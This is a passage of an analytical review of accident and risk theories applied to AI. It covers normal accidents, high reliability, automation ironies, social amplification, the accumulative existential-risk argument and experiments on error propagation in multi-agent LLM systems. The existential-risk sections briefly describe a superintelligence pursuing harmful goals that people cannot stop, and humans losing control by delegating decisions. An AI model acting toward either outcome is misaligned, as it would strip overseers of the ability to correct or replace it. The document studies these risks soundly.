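People also change their behaviour when they know that a backup exists. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards might make a nuclear site less secure, because a new guard could be a traitor, each guard might leave the work to the others, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* replies that such arguments are a reason to choose the number of guards carefully, but do not rule out a substantial benefit from extra ones.

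Perrow concludes that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, since each attempt to prevent them adds complexity. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree that backups add complexity but reject his conclusion. Backups protect against random part failures but do little about design errors. Engineers can also remove a hazard, separate the parts or fit an interlock, which often makes the system simpler. For example, a hospital could bar an agent from changing prescriptions instead of adding a second agent to review the changes.

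### The high-reliability school

While Perrow studied disasters, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied why some dangerous work seldom goes wrong. They observed air traffic controllers, the crews of two aircraft carriers and the managers of a power grid. Karl Weick and co-authors later described five habits of organisations that do such work safely. Staff dwell on what could fail, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to whoever knows most about the problem. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

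Sagan set the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces Sagan's comparison, which includes these disagreements:

| | High reliability | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevention** | Good design and management can prevent accidents | Accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
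| **Rank of safety** | The first goal | One of several competing goals |
| **Backups** | Make a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| **Learning** | Works through trial and error, helped by simulation | Suffers from denial, faulty reports and rewritten history |

Borrie reports that Sagan found all the features of a normal-accident organisation in the handling of nuclear weapons, where the stakes and military discipline should make good management most likely to prevent accidents. In 1961 a bomber dropped two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and a single low-voltage switch stopped one of them from detonating. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip led US warning computers to report a massive Soviet missile attack. Sagan's conference abstract *Limits of safety* adds that parochial interests within these organisations limited what they learned from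 such events.

However, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues observe that the near misses could show either luck or a robust defence. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's own verdict from the book, that the military had less success than the public knew but more than anyone should have expected.

Another criticism, from Leveson and colleagues, is that the organisations the high-reliability school chose to study were not tightly coupled at all. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather. The sailor's authority works because it only extends to calling off a landing, which is almost always safe on a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot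 who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft.

The school's methods also depend on technology that changes slowly and that its operators understand almost completely. But AI developers replace their models every few months and cannot fully explain how they work. A hospital can still copy the rule about aborted landings and let any nurse stop an agent, but this makes patients safer only if the ward can work without the agent.

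### Can evidence refute the theory?

If accidents follow from complexity and tight coupling, industries in the top right cell of Perrow's chart, which have both, should have more of them. Leveson and colleagues object that commercial aviation, which is in that cell, has a remarkably low accident rate, whereas mining, lower on the chart, has always been dangerous. They also cite chemical plants as dangerous manufacturing that Perrow ranks low, but his chart places them among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Perrow could answer that mining accidents are mostly failures of single components, which the theory does not cover, but this defence reduces the range of accidents the theory explains. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined.

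Perrow admitted that the book's reasoning might be circular. He may have judged some industries to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents, and then looked for reasons. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, identify two further obstacles to refuting the theory. A long safe record doesn't rule out a future accident, and an analyst can draw the boundary of the system so that a given event does or does not count as a normal accident. They would still teach the theory, because societies continue to build systems as though it were false.

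These objections refute the claim that an accident must come eventually, but they do not refute the claim that more complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents, provided that researchers measure complexity and coupling before counting the accidents. Perrow cites a study of chemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that measured both and supported the theory.

### The ironies of automation

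Many accounts of AI safety count on a person to step in when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why that person may be unable to. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of the rest. The operator must also watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Several things then work against the operator:

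- Skills fade without practice, both the manual skill of controlling a process and the mental skill of diagnosing a fault.
- A person who has only been watching lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would come in up to half an hour before a shift to acquire it.
- People cannot stay alert for long to a display on which almost nothing happens.
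- Companies often choose a computer because it weighs more factors, or decides faster, than a person can. The person then has no way to check its decisions as they happen.

Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. The problem is also delayed, because the first people to supervise an automated plant learned the work by hand and their successors did not. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), unskilled monitors would not know what to look for.

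Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where a fault usually shows up as an abnormal reading. An AI-written summary that omits a drug allergy reads as smoothly as a correct one, so a nurse has even fewer signs that something is wrong. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that supervising groups of agents adds to the burden, because one agent's errors become another's inputs and are hard to trace. Their paper synthesises other research and does not test its model of how these risks interact, though trials have begun to measure skill loss directly. For cascades, the danger is that the human fallback decays over years when nobody needs it and is no longer there when the first long outage happens.

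### Accidents as failures of control

Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. As the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which engineers had expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. Leveson and colleagues use the case to distinguish reliability, which is meeting the specification, from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable losses.

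Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Each level, from legislators to managers to operators, sets limits on the level below and needs feedback to know whether those limits hold. Each controller, human or automated, also needs an accurate picture of what it controls. An accident occurs when the limits, the feedback or the picture is inadequate.

Dulac and colleagues apply this to Walkerton, a Canadian town where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The authorities had earlier closed a government laboratory that tested the water. Private companies took over the tests, but no rule required them to report bacteria to the ministries responsible, so officials no longer had the information they needed to act. An accident usually takes years to follow such a cut, and in the meantime managers become falsely confident that the cut was harmless and make more.

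The weakness of this view is that almost any accident looks like a failure of control in hindsight. It is most useful before an accident, for finding missing feedback. In the hospital, for example, an investigator would ask whether the nurses' corrections to AI summaries ever reach the model's developer.

Suppose an agent leaves an allergy out of a discharge summary and the patient dies. The theories lead to different expectations about what happens next in hospitals that use such agents. The table gives inferences from each theory and a finding that would count against it.

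| Theory | Expectation after the death | Contrary finding |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | The hospital blames a nurse and adds a check, and later a different combination of faults causes harm | Hospitals with simpler, looser systems have just as many such accidents |
| High reliability | Hospitals that study near misses and let staff stop the agent have fewer repeats | Those hospitals do no better than similar ones |
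| Ironies of automation | Nurses check closely at first, then catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare | The share they catch stays the same |
| Failures of control | Errors persist until someone repairs the missing feedback | Errors fall just as much where feedback is unchanged |

### Social amplification of risk

Three Mile Island also shows that public reaction can far exceed physical harm. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power across the United States. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a general account of such reactions.

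An event produces signals, such as casualty figures, pictures and official statements. Scientists, journalists, agencies, campaigners and friends pass the signals on, and each may dramatise some parts and leave out others. Kasperson and colleagues call these people and groups amplification stations, by analogy with radio. People then respond by avoiding a product, suing a company or demanding a law. These responses cause further harm, which spreads from the victims to the company, then to its industry and sometimes to other technologies. The same process can work in reverse, so that the public hardly notices a serious risk such as radon gas in homes.

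A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause a great deal if it suggests that the experts have lost control. The framework therefore predicts that the public reaction to a visible AI failure will depend more on what people think the failure means than on how many people it harms. A chatbot outage that affects millions might soon be forgotten, while one death caused by an AI-written summary at a hospital could damage AI companies that had no connection to that hospital.

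This framework offers a loose mechanism for how organisations affect public opinion. It can fit either a large or a small reaction after the fact, by calling the first amplification and the second attenuation. Critics also object that the radio metaphor implies a true signal that the public distorts. People who distrust a company may be reacting sensibly to how it behaved as well as to the harm it did. To test the framework, a researcher would have to rate the meaning of several AI failures in advance and then compare the ratings with the reactions.

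### The social licence

Social amplification starts from an event. The social licence model starts from the relationship that existed before it. Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants who worked with mining companies, developed the model around 2011 to explain why communities shut down some mines that had every legal permit. They describe four levels of community support, separated by three thresholds:

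1. The community withholds or withdraws its licence, and the project faces blockades, lawsuits or refused permits.
2. It accepts the project once it regards the company as legitimate, meaning that the company respects local rules and brings some benefit.
3. It approves of the project once the company is also credible, because it gives honest information and keeps its promises.
4. It identifies with the project once there is full trust, and will defend the company against critics.

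In this model, the outcome of a visible failure depends on how much the community supported the project beforehand. A community that approves of a data centre may drop to grudging acceptance, which lets the centre keep running, while one that barely accepts it may withdraw the licence over the same event. The company can regain support the way it first gained it, through conduct that neighbours can see for themselves.

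The two theories give different predictions for the planning board in the hospital example. Under social amplification, news of the death could turn residents against a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, whoever owns it. Under the licence model, residents judge the local developer by its noise, water use and promises, so the death would affect their view only if they saw the hospital and the data centre as one enterprise. Local votes and polls after a national scandal are the natural way to test this. A rise in opposition everywhere would favour amplification, while a rise mainly where developers had already behaved badly would favour the licence model.

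Another weakness of the licence idea is that nobody formally issues one, so a company and its opponents can each claim to speak for "the community". AI affects at least two communities: the data centre's neighbours, and the patients and workers elsewhere whom its models affect. A project could have the support of one group and lose that of the other.

### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

Some theories cover whole societies. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) describe how several systems can break down together and set off a crisis larger than any one of those breakdowns. They name three long-term causes: human activity has grown large relative to the Earth's resources, people, goods and information move faster through denser connections, and societies increasingly rely on the same practices and technologies.

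Stress may then build slowly until a system suddenly fails, several stresses may strike at once, or one failure may branch into many. If separate systems fail at about the same time, their crises can combine and spread across borders. The paper's cases come from 2008 and 2009, when an oil price spike coincided with the collapse of US mortgage lending. Expensive oil also raised food prices, both directly and by making it profitable to turn maize into fuel. Governments worsened shortages by restricting rice exports.

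In synchronous failure, a common cause weakens several systems, and the failure then propagates as each makes the others worse. Under this theory, AI could contribute when thousands of organisations adopt the same few models, because they lose some of the variety that would otherwise keep them from failing together.

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines a polycrisis as a causal entanglement of crises in several global systems that does more harm than the same crises would do separately. This definition is difficult to apply because it requires an estimate of how much harm each crisis would have done alone. Without that estimate, a polycrisis is hard to distinguish from separate crises that happen at the same time. The historian Niall Ferguson has dismissed the term for this reason, as a new name for the usual course of history.

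### The accumulative argument about AI

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Most writing on it concerns a single decisive event. In the standard scenario, a superintelligent system pursues a harmful goal and people cannot stop it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse.

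Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario for 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. No superintelligence is involved. The argument behind the scenario has five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

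1. *Many AI systems cause local disruption.* This is well supported. Outages, faulty summaries and attacks on coding assistants have all occurred.
2. *Disruption spreads along certain paths between economic, political and military systems.* The incident counts by van Eeten and colleagues bear this out for infrastructure, but most of those cascades stopped early, and the counts did not cover elections or armies.
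3. *Disruptions from different sources amplify one another.* Kasirzadeh cites Buldyrev and colleagues as showing that local failures can overload other components. Their model concerns lost connections, however, and contains no loads. Amplification is possible in theory, but so is damping. A wave of fake videos might make people more careful about the next one.
4. *The accumulated damage reduces society's ability to correct itself.* Walkerton and the ironies of automation show how a safeguard can decay unnoticed. Against this, Perrow observes that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or looser over time, as people learned from accidents. Which tendency is stronger for AI is an open question.
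5. *A modest shock then causes an unrecoverable collapse.* No evidence supports this directly. The scenario gives a chain of events from blackouts to war, but it does not show why the damage would be permanent.

Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie, and lists how different feedback loops interact as an open problem. One objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, and that recognising it helps identify what governments should monitor. That is a good reason to collect data, but it does not make the hypothesis more probable.

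### Recovery, substitution and permanence

The strongest objection to the accumulative argument is that people recovered from past failures. Rome's telephone service came back in 2004, the AI services that failed on 3 September 2026 returned within hours, and the world economy survived 2008. Civilisations have also collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more closely connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but weak evidence of irreversible collapse, since vaccines arrived within a year and trade revived.

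A better reply is that a run of recoveries may be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Borrie borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey that grows more confident with each daily feeding until the week of Thanksgiving. Perrow reports that after a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984, the US government found 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. In each case, some other condition for disaster, such as a crowd downwind, was missing.

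The accumulative hypothesis also allows for recoveries, provided that each leaves society a little weaker. Recovery times could provide evidence of this weakening. Research on ecosystem tipping points has found that some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach collapse. The hypothesis would gain support if organisations took longer to resume work after each comparable AI outage, and lose support if they recovered faster each time.

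Substitution is another reason to doubt that AI failures would cause a general collapse. A hospital can change suppliers or return to paper, and a country can buy chips or power elsewhere. Substitutes may share a weakness, and people's skills may have faded by the time they are needed. But a general collapse would require substitutes to fail in most places at once, which is less likely because organisations adopt AI at different speeds and for different work. This objection is strong today, but it would weaken if most organisations came to rely on the same few models and dismissed the staff who could work without them.

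Even a worldwide breakdown would not necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to a permanent breakdown into steps in which a failure spreads, intervention fails, a catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not establish the next. People live in many places under different conditions, and a recovered civilisation would not have to resemble the old one. A full account would therefore have to explain what permanently stops the survivors from rebuilding. The obstacles in Kasirzadeh's scenario are war and the loss of international cooperation, and societies have recovered from both before.

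Sienicki and Sienicki describe another route to permanence that needs no collapse. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone would not be enough, because people who can still replace a system or revise its powers have kept their influence. Investigators could at least test for this kind of loss by checking whether people can still do either.

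Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker form of the hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk. It requires only that harms compound and that society has become worse at absorbing them; the damage need not be permanent.

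## Controlled experiments on groups of AI agents

Accident theories rest mostly on case histories, because nobody can rerun Three Mile Island with one detail changed. Groups of AI agents are much easier to study because researchers can give them the same task hundreds of times, change one feature and compare the results. Researchers can also plant errors, which engineers call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous to wait for in a working system.

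The agents in these experiments are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each usually has a role, such as planner or checker. Agent orchestration is the software and rules that determine how they divide work, pass on results and check one another.

### Five ways to arrange agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations. Each combined one model, one arrangement of agents and one benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair, command-line tasks and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team:

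- In an independent team, three agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an extra agent called the orchestrator assigns work to three others and checks their results before combining them.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and look for agreement.
- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator directs the agents, but they can also message one another.

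Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

Centralised teams completed 63.1% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. Independent teams completed 17.0% of Minecraft tasks, compared with 56.8% for single agents, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was close to zero.

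The difference depends mainly on whether the work can be divided. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the stone and finished in three turns. A centralised team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, which added messages but no useful information.

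### What "amplified 17.2 times" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The 17.2 comes from a trace-level measure, which estimates how much extra work comes from coordination failures, based on the text that agents generate as they work. The paper also uses a task-level measure, which is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The 17.2 therefore does not mean that independent teams failed 17.2 times as often as single agents.

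| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The third column is calculated from the average completion rates in the second. Kim and colleagues themselves put the task-level measure at about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not have exceeded 1.87, the ratio for a team that failed every task, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks.

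The trace-level figure is hard to interpret. Agents in an independent team never exchange messages, so one agent's mistake cannot mislead another, and these teams had no coordination failures under the paper's own error classification. The figure doesn't measure total work either, since independent teams took only 58% more turns than single agents.

Trace-level amplification also did little to explain performance. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to success when the others stay the same. Amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658, where researchers usually require a value below 0.05). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correcting for testing 19 effects at once. However, the test was weak because each arrangement had a single amplification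 value for all benchmarks, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between the arrangements.

A simple bound shows how large a ratio of failure rates could be. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers n agents that each handle one part of a task and go wrong independently with probability p. The combined result fails if any part is wrong, so

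probability of failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If n agents each fail with the same probability, the team can fail at most n times as often as a single agent. If a central checker catches a share d of the errors, this limit falls to n(1 − d) times. In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change, and each has a 10% chance of error. Without a check, the change fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. A reviewer who catches half of the errors cuts this to 14.3%, or 1.43 times as often.

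The independent teams had three agents, so their bound is 3. In a separate experiment with up to nine agents, it would be 9. The figure of 17.2 exceeds both, which is further evidence that it measures something other than the chance of failure. It does not contradict the bound, because the bound concerns only whether the final result is wrong, and one error can cause many further errors or much wasted work. Banu cites the ordering of Kim's figures as support for central checking but warns against putting the figures into the formula.

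Other measurements give better evidence that checking reduces errors. Teams in which an orchestrator or the other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams were especially good at avoiding omissions. But they took almost four times as many turns as single agents and completed about the same share of tasks, so in this experiment the extra coordination cancelled the benefit of central checking.

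### Following a planted error

Final scores do not show how an error travelled. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) that measures each agent separately and then predicts what the whole workflow will do. It has four steps:

1. Run the workflow twice on the same question, once as normal and once with an error planted in the input. Keep everything else the same.
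2. Have another AI model compare the two runs at each agent. It scores, from 0 to 1, how much the agent's input changed and how much its output changed. There are separate scores for factual errors, invented claims, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.
3. Use many such pairs to estimate two matrices, or tables of numbers, for each agent. The input matrix A gives the share of each change in earlier outputs that reaches the agent. The response matrix M gives the share of each change in the agent's input that appears in its output, including cases where one kind of error turns into another.
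4. Multiply the matrices along every path from the planted error to the final answer, and add up the paths.

For three agents in a chain, the predicted change in the final answer is

y = M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁A₁z

where z is the planted change. The input-output model also adds up effects along paths, but here the workflow ends after a fixed number of steps, so there is no endless loop.

In an invented example, a hospital uses three agents in a chain. The first extracts facts from a patient's chart, the second summarises them, and the third writes discharge instructions. Each agent reads the full output of the one before. Someone plants a wrong drug dose in the chart, with a score of 0.5 for factual error and 0 for invented claims.

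| Agent | What it does with errors | Factual error in its output | Invented claims in its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Passes on 90% of factual errors | 0.45 | 0 |
| Summariser | Passes on 50% of factual errors, and adds invented claims equal to 30% of them | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Writer | Passes on 80% of factual errors and 70% of invented claims; also turns 20% of invented claims into factual errors and 10% of factual errors into invented claims | 0.207 | 0.117 |

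For example, the writer's factual error is 0.8 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.207. The summariser catches half of the original error but makes up a reason for the dose, and the writer then treats part of that reason as fact.

If the writer also reads the extractor's notes directly and gives the two sources equal weight, its factual error rises to 0.284 because the new path bypasses the summariser. Improving the summariser also becomes less useful. Halving the share of each error that the summariser passes on would then lower the writer's factual error only to 0.232, while the same improvement in the writer would lower it to 0.142. The best place for a check therefore depends on the paths between agents as well as on how each agent behaves.

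Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six kinds of workflow with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The main tests used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For each experimental condition, they compared the predicted strength of propagation with the measured strength. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression. Direct regression predicts the change in the final answer from the planted error without accounting for the agents in between.

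REPA was less impressive at predicting the size of the changes. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. The rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. The AI model that scored the runs for these predictions received notes about the planted error, with instructions not to use them as evidence. If the notes influenced it anyway, the correlations could be too high, although both methods used the same scores.

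The same paper compares an error in one agent's input with an error in the input all the agents share. A shared factual error reduced accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to one agent reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points. The common cause did far more harm than spread from a single agent, probably because no agent had a correct version to compare with the error. In one test of a mesh, in which the agents have many connections to one another, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8%.

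In a further test, the researchers disabled selected agents by telling them to return only a placeholder. Accuracy fell from 32% to 17%. Each repair method could restore the original instructions of one agent. REPA estimated how much of each agent's decline came from the agents before it, and restored the agent with the largest unexplained decline. This brought accuracy back to about 31%. In a separate test, REPA found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only local changes.

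This result is encouraging for repair, but the error was a placeholder, which is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong dose. REPA also had a healthy run of the same question for comparison. A hospital that discovers a bad discharge letter could rerun an old version of the workflow, but it would need to know which version was healthy.

### Agents that correct one another

A chain of agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations, claims that a model makes without factual support, in 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. They divided the answers into individual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 using reference facts and an AI judge.

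In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. When the researchers followed claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as preserved hallucinations and 7.3% as amplified. Most of the others disappeared from the answer. Some of those deletions removed useful information, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent with access to reference documents was more accurate than the last agent in the chain, at 0.815, but had a higher hallucination score, at 0.352.

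Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third in the main runs, since LLaMA's overall score equals the third agents' score. LLaMA may hallucinate less. A second set of runs, with the models in different orders, helps separate the effect of model choice from the effect of reading earlier answers. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went third. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to account for a little over half of the fall in the main runs.

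A study by Barrak, described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), found much less correction in a workflow with a planner, an executor and a critic. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received, and a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure. The two results are compatible if false claims are easier to correct than bad plans. An agent can use its training to recognise a false statement about DNA, but it may have no reason to look for a step missing from a plan.

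Delays can grow along a workflow too. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) added one second to a single step and measured how much longer the whole job took. A simple workflow with two agents took about one second longer. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents write software together, delaying a reply from the model lengthened the job by 48 times the original delay on average. The median was 14 times, so a few very long runs must have raised the average. Some of the extra time may reflect ordinary variation between runs, since agents can take different steps when the same job is repeated.

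### Shared errors and second opinions

Voting and second opinions work best when agents make different mistakes. If three models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model.

A model monoculture exists when many systems rely on the same model or on models with similar training. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than varied, less precise judgements. Errors in a monoculture are a common-cause failure because they are correlated even though no agent has misled another.

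*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures such overlap by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same basic design. It was also greater between more accurate models, so as models improve, they may share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

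*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) expresses the overlap as an effective number of forecasters. If N forecasters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68 and were worth 1.4 forecasters. For agents that used different models, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten of them worth 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. That limit is about 1.5 for copies of one model and 2.5 for different models. In the experiment, a market of ten agents with the same model was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

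Agents can share errors without any contact. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, models questioned separately still agreed with one another. Contact may add to the problem. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents become more alike as they interact, and the remedies it tested did not prevent this.

Choosing a more varied group of models reduces errors modestly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for variety with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On one test of professional and academic knowledge, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but there the varied groups also left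 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. In a hospital, leaving a question unanswered and passing it to a nurse may be much better than giving a confident wrong answer.

Choosing a varied group of models can mean including weaker ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group with 72% average accuracy answers correctly while a group with 81% fails, because nearly all of the stronger models share the same error. But when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams, the teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better. A second model is most useful if it is about as good as the first and fails on different questions.

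Shared errors also weaken central checking. In Banu's example, the reviewer catches half of all errors. If half of the errors came from a blind spot that the reviewer shares, it would catch none of those and half of the rest, or a quarter of all errors. The software change would then fail 20.9% of the time instead of 14.3%. A check by another copy of the same model may therefore provide much less protection than one would expect from its record on ordinary errors.

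When agents divide a task instead of voting on it, shared errors can make failure less frequent. If Banu's three agents always erred together, the change would fail 10% of the time instead of 27.1%, but every part would be wrong at once. Similarly, when many organisations use one model, most days may pass without failures, but a failure affects all of them.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to calculate how much money a firm needs in reserve to cover losses from its AI agents. A firm with 256 independent agents needs $153 per agent, because their losses rarely coincide. If all 256 share a base model, it needs $782 per agent. The amounts depend on the model's assumptions, but the reason for the difference applies more generally. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for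 simulated markets, where shared errors do not average out as the number of agents grows. Each trade also changes the prices other agents see, so the errors can build up over time.

### From test tasks to working organisations

Most agent teams in these experiments were small. The main tests by Kim and colleagues used three working agents, sometimes with an orchestrator, and Jamshidi and colleagues report results for chains of two and three agents. A large organisation may run hundreds of agents from several suppliers, with different permissions and no single orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent seven turns, but they extrapolated from a curve fitted to much smaller teams.

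The results also depend on the models, most of which are now old or small. Kim and colleagues repeated one benchmark with three newer models. With GPT-5.2, independent teams still did 22.2% worse than a single agent, but they did 11.1% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 5.9% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash. A finding that reverses between models of similar ability should not guide the design of a hospital system until it has been retested on the models the hospital will use.

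Many of the experiments, including those on REPA and hallucination, used questions with known answers. The benchmarks in Kim's study also have fixed criteria for success, though they are closer to real work because agents must use tools and react to what they find. In a hospital, nobody has the correct discharge letter in advance. Mistakes there may also be harder to undo, since an agent might already have sent a message or ordered a drug before another agent checks its work.

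None of the experiments took place in a working organisation. They end at the agents' final output, before a nurse notices the wrong dose or gives it to a patient. They can therefore estimate how strongly errors pass between agents, but not how strongly agents' errors affect organisations. Experiments that plant errors also do not measure how often such errors arise in normal use. A workflow that passes on 40% of serious errors is safer than one that passes on 20% if its agents make a tenth as many.

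A hospital could fill part of this gap by following REPA's first steps. It could plant errors in copies of old, anonymised charts and run its own agents on both the originals and the altered copies, without risk to patients. It would have to test its nurses and agents together to learn how many of the remaining errors the nurses would catch on a busy night shift.

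## Trials, natural experiments and surveys of organisations that use AI

An AI agent can harm an organisation by stopping, giving wrong answers or damaging records. An organisation that gains little from AI can also spend less on it. Both effects depend on how much work people do with AI and how well they could do that work without it.

### Trials with and without AI

METR (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run two trials that let developers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. The developers worked on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. They listed tasks from their own projects before learning which ones they could do with AI.

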